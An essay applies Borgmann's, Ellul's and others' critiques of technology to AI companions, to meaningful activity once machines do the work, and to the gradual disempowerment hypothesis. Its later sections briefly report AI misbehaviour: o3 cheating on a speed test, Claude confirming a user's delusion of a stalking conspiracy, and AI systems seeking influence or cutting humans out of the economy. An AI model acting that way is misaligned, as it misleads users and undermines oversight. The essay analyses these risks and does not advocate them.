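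Borgmann denied that a few good examples could settle the matter. He imagined a Dutch visitor who criticises America for giving too little foreign aid, and an American who responds by producing three friends' cheques to Oxfam. The cheques are real, but they don't answer the criticism. In his review of Verbeek's book *What Things Do* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he agreed that people can involve themselves intensely with Bach through a CD player, but asked whether they actually do.

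This is a fair reply. If some devices are engaging, Borgmann's case depends on how people typically use them, which is a question for surveys. The American government's time-use survey gives him some support. People aged 15 and over watch television for more than two and a half hours a day on average, and they spend about 20 minutes on sport and exercise. But the survey doesn't show how they would spend the time without television, or how much of their viewing is as engaging as watching a match with friends.

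The American philosophers Dreyfus and Spinosa (1997), in *Highway bridges and feasts*, disagree with Borgmann on other grounds. They accept that family meals and footbridges help protect people from a purely technological way of life. But they argue that Heidegger, whose work Borgmann started from, also found a way to affirm technological things alongside simple ones. In a 1951 lecture, Heidegger included the highway bridge among his examples of bridges. On their reading, someone can enjoy the speed and freedom of the highway in the afternoon and a slow family dinner in the evening, so long as neither becomes the only way she knows how to live.

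Borgmann would keep the motorway too, but only as background. The practical question is whether people can keep their use of devices from spreading into the rest of their lives. In 2007 he described a man who puts his telephone on the dinner table because he is expecting an important call. While he waits, he reads an email and checks the sports results, and when he looks up, everyone else has left. Borgmann concluded that people need some times and places without devices, and even someone who values motorways could reasonably agree.

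### What Borgmann would change

Borgmann did not want to abolish devices. He wrote in his last years that nobody could replace the water supply with village wells, or public transport with horse-drawn carriages. He wanted people to keep devices in the background and use them to support focal practices. Aagaard suggests the induction hob as an example, since it heats a pan quickly and leaves the cooking to the cook. Borgmann advised people to eat together at home and put the television somewhere out of the way. He wanted governments to fund playing fields, festivals and pleasant public spaces.

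Borgmann also wanted an economy with two parts. Large automated industries would keep making what they make best, while smaller local businesses would use skilled labour to produce goods such as food, furniture and crafts. Near the end of his life he was encouraged by organic farming, the revival of crafts, and plans for cities where people can reach work, shops and schools within fifteen minutes on foot or by bicycle.

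The local, skilled part of Borgmann's economy would face a permanent problem with prices. Suppose, ignoring materials, that a joiner needs 40 hours to make a table, that he and his customers all earn $30 an hour, and that a factory sells a similar table for $200. The joiner's table costs $1,200, six times as much. If factories become more productive and everybody's wages double while the factory's price stays the same, the joiner has to charge $2,400, twelve times as much. His table still costs a customer 40 hours' pay, but the factory table now costs her a little over three hours' pay instead of nearly seven, so she has more reason to choose it. The local part would therefore need subsidies, or customers who care about more than the price.

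Michelfelder points out that many people lack the time or money for the focal practices Borgmann recommends, and Michael Power thinks only "heroic or saintly" people could manage such a life. A nurse on night shifts, for example, can't decide to be home at seven. Borgmann answered that people still have some choice and that public facilities would make the choice easier, but he admitted that his proposals might look like "pretty weak tea" beside climate change and inequality. His proposals also depend on people having enough free time, so a shorter working week might do more for the culture of the table than jazz festivals would.

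### Is an AI companion a device?

*A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* (2026) extends Borgmann's analysis to AI. It describes three ways in which people relate to technology, and the same object can fall under any of them:

- Someone treats a technology as an *instrument* when she uses skill and has some understanding of how it works, like a pianist at a piano or a mechanic who restores old cars.
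- She treats it as a *device* when she gets a commodity from hidden machinery with little effort, as most drivers do.
- She treats it as a *companion* when it takes a person's place. It may replace somebody else, as when she confides in a chatbot, or it may replace her, as when it writes her apology.

The essay concludes that chatbot companions have the structure of devices, but that the commodity they provide, human presence, is new. It also claims that a chatbot does not provide real company as a friend does, whereas a boiler produces the same heat as a fireplace. The essay offers little argument for this claim and relies mainly on two religious thinkers, Martin Buber and Noreen Herzfeld.

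Much about a chatbot fits Borgmann's pattern. It answers at once, almost anywhere, and takes hardly any skill to use. Its machinery is so well hidden that even its developers can't fully explain how it produces an answer. Like the thermostat, it spares its user from dealing with other people. A friend may be tired, in a bad mood or in need of help herself, but the user of a companion app doesn't have to make such allowances. In Borgmann's terms, a friend's needs are often a good burden, because people become close partly by looking after each other.

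The device paradigm fits a chatbot less well in that a chatbot has no single commodity. The same system can write a program, explain a lease or keep somebody company, so classifying its uses makes more sense than classifying the system.

Borgmann's point about interchangeable machinery gives a more revealing test of whether an AI companion is a device. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with the newer GPT-5. For people who wanted answers, this was a routine replacement of machinery. But others protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company brought the old model back for paying customers. These users refused a supposedly better equivalent, which people seldom do with a device. They may have been attached to that particular model, as they might be to a person. Or they may have objected because GPT-5 wrote in a cooler manner, which changed the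 commodity itself. In that case, they might never have noticed a new model that sounded exactly like the old one. If this second explanation is right, the companion was a device, though its users didn't think of it as one.

The essay's best example is the bedtime story. A father can make one up, read one from a book, or ask a language model to produce a ten-minute story for a seven-year-old while he does the washing-up. The child hears a decent story in each case, but if he leaves the model to tell it, she misses the time with her father. According to the essay, he could also invent a story with her, using the model to suggest the next twist, but the technology probably doesn't encourage this because leaving the model to tell the story is so much easier.

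## What would fill a good life if machines did the work?

The English edition of *The Technological Society* (1964) ends with a look at the year 2000. Ellul had read forecasts by American and Soviet scientists that the Paris weekly *L'Express* published in 1960. The scientists expected regular trips to the moon, synthetic food, metals from seawater and ordinary rock, and an end to famine and disease. Electronic banks would hold all knowledge and send it straight into people's nervous systems, so nobody would have to study.

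Ellul complained that none of the scientists explained what this abundance would be for. Happiness was the obvious answer, but one of the scientists, a specialist in nervous diseases, also expected doctors to be able to change people's emotions at will. Ellul pointed out that people could then feel happy without the comforts, even in the worst poverty.

This is unfair to part of the forecast, because curing a sick child needs no further purpose. The question is fairer once people have food, health and shelter. The economist John Maynard Keynes raised it in 1930. O'Neill and colleagues recall his fear that an end to scarcity would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose". They also cite research showing that the jobs easiest to automate tend to be less satisfying, so losing them might not matter much. But that research used data from 2013, and AI has since begun to do work that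 people love.

### A test for activities

Borgmann's answer was focal practices, the regular skilled activities that matter to people for their own sake. His account suggests a test for whether an activity could still be worth doing when machines can do everything better:

- It takes skill, which improves with practice.
- It brings people together.
- It centres on something real, such as a meal or a mountain.
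- It would lose its point if a device delivered the result.

The last condition needs care because most activities produce a useful result and are also worth something in themselves. For a given person, let *P* be the value of the result, *D* the value of doing the work, and *e* the burden of the effort. Without a machine, she will do the work if *P* + *D* is greater than *e*. If a machine supplies the result for free, she has *P* either way, so she will do the work only if *D* alone is greater than *e*.

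Cooking can be a chore or something people want to do. A parent would probably let a machine make packed lunches but might still want to cook for friends. Lindsey Smith, Shu Wen Ng and Barry Popkin reported in 2013 that the share of American women who cooked on a given day fell from 92 per cent in the mid-1960s to about two-thirds in 2007–08, as ready meals and restaurants spread. Among men it rose from 29 to 42 per cent. Some of those men were taking over a chore from wives with paid jobs, but others seem to have taken up cooking as it became easier to avoid.

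### Chess on a phone

A great many people still play chess, even though machines mastered it long ago. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat anyone. Averre (2026), in *Chess is booming*, reports that Chess.com grew from 35 million accounts in June 2020 to more than 277 million in November 2026. He attributes most of the growth to the pandemic, smartphones and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Many of the accounts must be nearly idle. Members played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, and about 30 million people playing twice a day could account for all of them.

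Chess clearly meets the first and last conditions. In *How can humans prosper in the AI era?* (2026), the chess grandmaster Polgar and Rubik, the inventor of the Rubik's Cube, argue that the joy of such puzzles lies in thinking, failing and discovering. A faster solver can't do these things for someone else.

The other two conditions are more doubtful. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, told Averre that many newer fans have never been to a club and hardly any buy books. They play a couple of games a day on their phones, and starting one takes "two clicks". A club player has to leave the house and sit opposite the woman who beat her last week, whereas a phone player can find another stranger in seconds. Borgmann would have called this availability. Phones may have changed the social side of chess more than strong computers did.

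### Mathematics after the proofs of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. In November, working with Anthropic's AI, Claude, the company's Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. Many mathematicians were unhappy. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who is excited by the change, mentions a doctoral student who was stuck on one step of a proof. ChatGPT solved that step at the first attempt, and the student wondered what the point of it all was.

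Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that machines have been better than people at arithmetic for decades. Few mathematicians miss doing long division, which they could give up because they thought their real work was elsewhere. Many now say that proving theorems isn't the real work either, and cite a 1994 essay in which the American mathematician William Thurston argued that the aim of mathematics is human understanding.

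Sceptics accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts. The Xena post admits that a few years ago many mathematicians would have said their biggest prizes went to whoever proved the hardest theorems. But it argues that prize-winning proofs had long brought new understanding too, and some of the new results haven't. The mathematician Peter Scholze pointed out that an earlier record-breaking elliptic curve, a type of equation that number theorists study, came with a geometric explanation, while the next two came with only equations. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of computer-checked code. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

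De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something that gives people no insight isn't a proof, so mathematics is not under threat. But the computer checks establish that the theorem is true, which mathematicians had wanted to know since 1859, and redefining "proof" won't give anyone back the chance to find out first.

But understanding meets the fourth condition, because nobody can understand something without doing some thinking. On the day of the Riemann announcement, an amateur opened a topology textbook that had been out of his reach a few weeks earlier. In *A Second-Rate Mind's Apology*, shoubidouwah (2026) writes that people will still make discoveries for themselves, but "will just never be the first" to make them.

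Mathematics seems safer as something to study than as a career, because an amateur doesn't need anyone to pay him for it. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, wants the profession to give less credit for solving a problem first and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining, checking and improving proofs. This would be useful now, while AI proofs are often hard to follow. But AI will probably learn to explain them too, and universities would then have to decide how many people to employ for work they no longer need.

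### The hobbyists who rebuilt video games

Companies sell video games as machine code, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. In "matching decompilation", hobbyists write readable code, one function at a time, until it compiles into exactly the same machine code as the original. This used to take years for a medium-sized game, even with several people at work. In 2024 Luke Street, an amateur known as "encounter", set up the website decomp.dev to track such projects. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* describes the percentage meter that rose slowly towards 100 as volunteers matched each piece of code.

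On 15 October 2026 Street announced that he was shutting down the site. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that AI models such as GPT-6 Astra had made the work far easier. People were copying unfinished projects and "finishing" them with AI while giving little back to the volunteers who had started them. Others rushed out barely working PC versions. Street wrote that the meter had been fun "when every fraction of a percent took real human effort" but had become "a hollow numbers game".

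Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* reports that Street switched off the public index and stopped accepting new projects, but the site still tracks the existing ones. He doesn't think AI itself is the problem. He runs the site alone and says he has neither the energy nor the wish to define good decompilation and enforce his definition on hundreds of projects.

Decompilation is an awkward case for the idea that a practice will survive as long as its value doesn't depend on the product. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes Street's statement that the work was "primarily for research", to find out how much-loved games worked, and that playable versions were "not the sole reason" for it. If understanding was the aim, a volunteer could ignore the AI's version and carry on, as the amateur did with his topology, but the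 community still broke down.

Perhaps the volunteers cared more about the product than Street's announcement implies. Koebler lists several reasons for decompiling a game, such as moving it to a new machine, finding glitches that help players finish it faster, and preserving code that might disappear. Only some people did it purely for the challenge. But the idea also fails for chess, which has a product. Anand says even casual fans want to know who the best player is, and only a contest between people can determine that.

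### Why chess survived

A more important difference is that each chess game starts afresh, so two friends can play one regardless of what an engine is doing in another room. A video game needs decompiling only once, and an AI that does it has done it for everybody. Mathematical research is like decompilation in this respect, because a theorem needs proving only once.

Chess players can also keep machines out by agreement. They study with engines but forbid them during games, and chess sites close the accounts of people who cheat. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, the international federation allows computers, so top-level games now nearly always end in a draw. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics similarly promise not to publish AI-generated results, and some give up AI in their research altogether. But their promise doesn't bind OpenAI, which can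 still prove a theorem that a member has spent ten years on.

Decompilers also depended on one another, so their community could break down even if most of them enjoyed the work as much as ever. Suppose a project has ten volunteers. The first is willing to work alone, the second needs at least one companion, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten are content. If the first leaves because AI has made the project pointless to him, the tenth has only eight companions and leaves too. That leaves the ninth with only seven, so he also leaves, and the departures continue until nobody remains. Nine of the ten left only because they lost company.

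A practice therefore seems likely to survive if people can keep machines out of their own attempt and enough of them want to. Choirs, crosswords and running should survive. Volunteer programming and writing online encyclopedias, where people contribute to one shared product, should be less likely to last.

### Would life become a game?

The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits thought that playing games would be all people had left to do in a world of plenty. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she chooses to hit it with a club. In Suits's Utopia machines satisfy every need, so anyone who builds a house or solves a scientific problem there is also choosing to overcome an unnecessary obstacle. He concluded that game playing is the ideal of existence, since people would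 spend their time on it if nothing else needed doing.

Suits saw that many people would hate this. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper imagines Utopians who can't bear that their lives are only games. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better and that old problems need solving again, and they finally ban the machines. The passage now reads like an unkind description of the Association for Human Mathematics, although some members object to AI for other reasons, such as its effect on the planet. Suits's conclusion is also too narrow, because two friends watching the sea aren't overcoming any obstacle and would have no reason to stop in Utopia.

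In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that most people would be better off without paid work, but worries that automation will cut the link between what they do and what happens in the world. People could try to keep up with the machines by upgrading their bodies and brains, but Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, where people find purpose in games and other low-stakes pursuits, on or off a computer. Borgmann would object that people can walk away from such pursuits whenever they like. But a league, a team or a strict teacher can make it harder to quit, and players gain real skill even when the stakes are low.

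In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if machines did their jobs and their shopping and raised children better than parents can, and a pill kept them fit without going to the gym. This would remove the practical reason for most leisure as well as for work, a condition he calls deep redundancy. He thinks a good life could still include pleasure, interesting experience, activities people value in themselves, goals they set themselves or give one another, and ties to other people and to traditions.

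Ellul's remark about the nerve specialist applies here. If a drug can supply the pleasure of playing chess, pleasure is no longer a reason to play. Bostrom's list includes reasons that a drug wouldn't remove, since it can't supply the game itself or keep a promise to a friend. Those reasons matter only to people who care about more than how they feel, but most people seem to.

### Only a hobby?

A harder objection is that a practice that meets no need is only a hobby. This applies to Borgmann's own example, because the family's stove gave everyone a job that mattered only because they would otherwise have been cold. If someone lights a wood fire in a centrally heated house and lets it go out, the house stays warm.

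When people's work is needed, they keep at it on days when they don't feel like it, and they know that somebody is better off for it. Work they simply choose to do doesn't obviously have either effect. Commitments can replace need in keeping people at a task. A singer with a concert in June will go to rehearsals in February, and Borgmann recommended a fixed dinner time for much the same reason.

The second, being needed, is harder to replace. Most British lifeboat crews are volunteers, but their work is more than a hobby because people would drown without them. If machines carried out every rescue, going out in the boats would be only a hobby. Some needs, however, are for a particular person. A child may want her father to tell the story, and a widow may want her old friends at the table. A machine can't meet these needs by doing the job better, though it can make people stop having them.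 A father would therefore lose more if his child came to prefer the machine's stories than if the machine merely told better ones.

So the objection is partly right. Activities that nobody else relies on would be easier to drop, and they wouldn't give people the economic and political influence that workers have when their labor is needed. But calling something a hobby doesn't make it trivial. The amateur reading topology says his progress fills him with purpose, even though he never thought mathematics depended on him.

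### What people do with free time

The evidence on people who have stopped working seems discouraging. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The villagers had plenty of time to read and the library had stopped charging fees, but the number of books borrowed fell by about half in two years. Many men could hardly say how they had spent the day. The villagers were also poor, humiliated and often hungry, so the study is better evidence about the effects of unemployment than about how people would live if machines provided for them.

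Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis found that in the American recession that began in 2007, people spent about half of the working time they lost on leisure, mostly sleep and television, and roughly a third on housework and similar tasks. This agrees with Borgmann's view that tired or discouraged people choose what is easiest to start. But most of them presumably hoped to find another job, and few people take up something as demanding as the cello when they expect to have only six months for it.

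Lottery winners come closer to living in abundance. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported in 2020 that Swedes who won large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives for over a decade. Another Swedish study found that winners cut their yearly earnings by only about 1 per cent of the prize, so most of them kept working. They may have enjoyed their jobs, or had little else to do while their friends were at work. No study can yet show what people would do if nobody had to work, because jobs still determine when most people are free and whom they meet.

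### Whose idea of a good life?

The test may also impose one taste on everyone. It rates a dinner party above a football match on television, and it suits healthy, educated people with confidence in their abilities. A woman with dementia who sits in the sun with her neighbours uses little skill, but she may be having a very good afternoon. The four conditions therefore describe at most one valuable part of a good life, which convenient devices tend to crowd out.

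The requirement that an activity involve something real is the hardest to apply. Borgmann used it to rank running in the hills above a simulator. The decompilers of old video games met his conditions rather well, since they worked together for years at a difficult skill, and their code either matched the original or did not, however much they wanted it to. Borgmann would probably have thought little of spending evenings this way, so judging the decompilers by his conditions is fairer than judging them by his taste.

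Danaher avoids ranking activities by borrowing an idea from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a world of many communities that people could join or leave as they liked. This respects people's differences, but it assumes that the communities will still exist. Someone who wants to decompile a game with other people now has fewer places to look, although nobody has forbidden it. A government could let people judge what is worth doing and still pay for halls, shorten the working week, and help groups enforce their own rules about machines.

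## Did these critics foresee gradual disempowerment?

A government will pay for village halls and shorten the working week only if it cares what people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (*Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025) set out the gradual disempowerment hypothesis in detail. They argue that governments may stop caring what people want once AI does most of the work, and that people's loss of power could be permanent.

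### The argument in six claims

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will collect those rewards more effectively.
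5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to command resources or change anything, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Most of the argument rests on the implicit influence in the second claim. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas wanted wages, and she has money because somebody needs her work. Nobody had to vote for this arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook how important it is because they have never seen an economy without it.

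An invented example shows how people could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it to workers. AI then makes the economy ten times as large, and the workers' share falls to 10 per cent. They now receive 100, two-thirds more than before, but spending of the other 900 largely determines what the economy makes. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can no longer afford necessities. If the workers used to spend 20 on housing, and demand for land from data centres made the same homes ten times as expensive, those homes would now cost 200, twice the workers' income.

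The change could begin before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to do bookkeeping in five years has less reason to train as a bookkeeper, and firms have less reason to train her. The resulting shortage of bookkeepers gives firms another reason to buy the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues apply an evolutionary argument to culture. Harmful ideas have always spread, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. A mild early example they give is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

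States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and some of those people can refuse orders. In October 1989 the East German security forces in Leipzig let some 70,000 demonstrators march, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open. A government with automated police wouldn't have to worry about officers refusing orders out of conscience.

### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, would shift the burden from one system to another. People would depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenues and can ignore their citizens. The companies would also have the money to lobby against the tax, much as tobacco firms spent decades influencing laws and public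 attitudes.

*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process. It accepts the comparison and concludes that governments should pass the tax now, while they still have a reason to. But it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty", which is wrong about the two Gulf states. Most Saudi citizens live fairly comfortably but have very little say in how they are governed, so Saudi Arabia is a better example of relative disempowerment than of poverty.

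Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It had parties, courts and unions long before it found the oil in 1969. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that oil tends to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using much longer histories, found in 2011 that it doesn't make countries more authoritarian. If Norway is a guide, countries that enter the age of AI with strong institutions could keep them. But the Norwegian state has always depended on its citizens' work and taxes.

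### Earlier versions

Nick Bostrom included slow erosion of human values in his list of existential risks in 2002. In 2019 Paul Christiano proposed a mechanism for it. He argued that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, so society will get better at reducing reported crime, for example, faster than at preventing crime. He also worried about AI systems that learn to seek influence because influence helps them score well.

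The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web" in 2023. In this scenario, companies automate to work faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because they are faster too. Eventually a mine, a robot factory and a power company could supply one another without employing people or selling to them. None of these companies would have a commercial reason to keep the air breathable. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually hand over control to AI and die out as a result. This is a personal judgement, and other researchers give very different numbers.

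Some people hope to keep their influence by owning shares in the automated companies. The AI researcher Beren Millidge answered in 2025 that the English landed aristocracy owned most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost power to factory owners. The aristocrats' land kept its value, but the economy grew around industry instead.

### People as a source of error

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul wrote that the "progressive elimination of man from the circuit" had to continue. Automatic pilots could already land some supersonic aircraft, and punched-card machines had taken over office statistics. People get tired, lose heart and make unpredictable choices. He complained that a tenth of all telephone calls were wrong numbers, and summed up the technician's view as "Eliminate the individual, and excellent results ensue." Kulveit and colleagues describe something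 very similar when they imagine governments that "route around human input as a source of error or delay".

Ellul thought industry would replace workers sooner "if capitalism were not an obstacle", whereas Kulveit and colleagues think competition between companies is one of the main reasons industry will replace them at all. So far Kulveit and colleagues look right, since private companies build the most capable AI and sell it partly as a way to save labour.

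Ellul also expected technique to reshape the people it couldn't replace. He tells of a test pilot who had to give up flying because his wife wept with joy every evening when he came home, which made him think about accidents. In Ellul's chain of techniques, the economy needs a stronger state and the state needs propaganda. This resembles the way the economy, culture and the state affect one another in *Gradual Disempowerment*. But a state that could do without workers wouldn't need to convince them of anything. Ellul was describing a system that still needed people, and he feared what it would do to get their cooperation.

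Ellul did not think politics could help. In *The Technological System*, he says that the state has itself become technical and that the public is "half a century behind the reality". He gives the example of speeding. Manufacturers could save lives by fitting engines that can't exceed 65 miles an hour, but nobody proposes it, because once fast cars are possible people want them. The example works for private cars, but the European Union has required speed limiters on heavy lorries since the 1990s, so voters and officials don't always demand whatever engineers can build.

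In the same passage Ellul concedes that the people could halt technical growth, but that this would bring an economic decline they were "in no way ready to accept". That is a weaker claim than the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both influence and any realistic way to regain it. People who could halt technical growth but are unwilling to accept the economic decline still have a way to regain control.

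### No way out, and no wish to leave

Illich's idea of radical monopoly describes how people might lose that way back, because the alternatives disappear. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people may one day need AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts. But the institutions Illich criticised, such as hospitals and car companies, needed customers, so they had some reason to keep people alive and able to pay. Companies in the production web no longer have that reason, and Illich never considered that possibility.

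Borgmann and Postman help explain why people might not object. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an AI can give the average person unlimited affection and patience at any hour, which other people can't. Borgmann called this availability, and he would have expected people to accept it gratefully. Postman compared a culture's ways of dealing with information to an immune system and thought technopoly had disabled it. Kulveit and colleagues likewise say that societies lack the "cultural antibodies" to resist skilful AI propaganda and enchanting digital partners, and that AI may change culture too fast for people to develop these antibodies.

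Neither Borgmann nor Postman asked what would happen to people's bargaining power. A man who prefers his AI companion to his neighbours has lost something by Borgmann's standards, but he can still go on strike unless an AI also does his job.

### Had people already lost control by 1954?

The most serious disagreement is about the past. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have served people fairly well and will do so until AI makes people unnecessary. Ellul thought people had already lost control when he wrote. If he was right, the following decades should have brought people more comfort and better management, but moral and political demands should have achieved little unless they also made society more efficient. *Gradual Disempowerment* implies instead that welfare and rights should have kept improving for as long as economies and states needed most people.

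Global life expectancy rose from about 46 years in 1950 to about 73 in 2023. France spent roughly 13 per cent of its national income on public social programmes in 1960 and spends more than 30 per cent today. In 1965 French wives gained the right to take a job and open a bank account without their husbands' permission, and the United States passed the Voting Rights Act, which let millions of black southerners vote. Dictatorships in Portugal, Greece and Spain ended in the following decade.

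This record is hard to reconcile with the view that people had lost control by 1954. Ellul could answer that healthy people work better and that employers wanted women's labour. This is partly true, but it doesn't explain pensions very well. Retired people produce little and cost a great deal, and a state that cared only about efficiency would spend the money on something else.

Pensions are also some evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' suspicion that being needed protects people more than voting does. Pensioners have little to offer a modern state except their votes, and governments treat them with great care. The end of conscription is similar evidence. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and France in 2001, and neither took the vote away from the young men it no longer needed as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that both states still needed them as taxpayers,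 and that workers defend pensions because they expect to retire. In 1995, strikes largely by railway workers forced the French government to drop part of its pension reform.

Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on the people they enslaved, but this did not make them serve those people's interests. The railway workers had power because they could stop working and go home. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse, so Illich's concern with exit is relevant here. People could therefore lose influence while their work is still necessary, if employers or governments made it too hard to withhold.

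### The robots Ellul refused to fear

In 1954 Ellul expected the "electronic brain" to exceed any human being's intellectual powers. By 1977 he scorned such ideas, and in *The Technological System* he calls talk of a machine that lives, thinks or reproduces itself "infantile anthropocentrism". He also dismisses two 1960s films, *Alphaville*, in which a computer rules a city, and *2001*, in which a computer kills the crew of a spaceship. He thought such stories were horrible but reassuring, because a director can safely attack a world that will never exist while the audience ignores the one it lives in.

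He had a point about the audience. Kulveit and colleagues similarly complain that research on AI risk concentrates on misuse and sudden takeovers. They say people following ordinary incentives could cause gradual disempowerment without any deliberate action by AI.

But Ellul's theory explains technical progress by what people do, so it can't account for a machine that pursues something its makers didn't want. When OpenAI's o3 model cheated on METR's speed test, no person had chosen that method. Kulveit and colleagues treat misaligned AI agents as a separate danger. They argue that making each AI obedient wouldn't be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, but they don't argue that it's unnecessary. Someone who relied on Ellul alone would prepare for gradual disempowerment but dismiss the danger of misaligned agents.

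### Would people put up with it?

*How To Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company called an "A-corp" for AI agents, addresses the objection that such companies might come to own much of the economy. It argues that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Governments could tax the A-corps and give the money to workers who lose their jobs. Such taxes might even do less damage than taxes on people, since a heavily taxed worker may work less and an AI probably wouldn't.

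This answer is right that voting doesn't depend on having a job. But Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue. They worry that politicians will rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws say, that voters will get their news from AI, and that a government with other sources of income will lose little by ignoring election results. A defender of this answer would have to explain why votes would still constrain the government when voters have no other leverage.

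The fullest criticism so far comes from the Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?* He accuses *Gradual Disempowerment* of technological determinism, much as sociologists accused Ellul. He says the paper includes only feedback that makes matters worse and treats the public as onlookers, when in fact people interpret what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. He also doubts that everyone will lose influence at the same speed or in the same way, because the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers more strongly.

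Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. He calls one possible result a "social singularity", a break in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI. The break would change how people develop such AI, perhaps before any exists. If enough people believe the forecast of disempowerment, they may prevent it from coming true.

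Some of this is unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and revolutions at some length, as checks they expect AI to weaken. They also say people can still intervene. On national differences, they answer that a country that limits AI to protect its citizens may fall behind one that doesn't, as in the game between two rivals described earlier. The most powerful countries would then be those whose people had the least influence.

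But Jedlička is right that they say too little about when resistance works. His own example, the machine-breakers, isn't encouraging, because he admits their direct effect was mostly short-lived. Later British workers won shorter hours and safer factories through unions and the vote. In 2023 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days and won rules on how studios may use AI. They could do this because the studios still needed writers. If they had waited until AI could write the scripts, a strike would have cost the studios nothing.

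Resistance is likely, as Jedlička says, but it will probably be most effective early, when the harm is still small and hard to see. He accepts that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before unrest broke out. By then, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*, protesters might face automated police.

### What the numbers show so far

Labour's share of income is the most obvious thing to watch. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed near 60 per cent of American output for over a century, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which leaves out farms and government, put it at roughly 63 per cent in 2000 and just under 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that labour's share also fell worldwide, by about five percentage points between 1975 and 2012, and attributed roughly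 half of the fall to cheaper equipment, especially computers.

Most of the American decline came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI of the present kind can't have caused it. The figures show that labour can lose a noticeable part of its share over a generation without citizens losing the vote, but not what would happen if the share fell to 10 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to measure AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's, and to track how many major corporate decisions AI makes. These measures would be more useful than labour's share, which can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

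There is also some direct evidence on individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't their own, or with actions they would regret. The most common severe problem was the risk of false beliefs. For example, Claude told users who believed a conspiracy was stalking them that the evidence was "CONFIRMED". Severe risk of this kind appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,100.

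Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and in 0.018 per cent they had done something they regretted, such as sending a former partner a message Claude had written. One typical complaint was "it wasn't me". These are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to say it misled them. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

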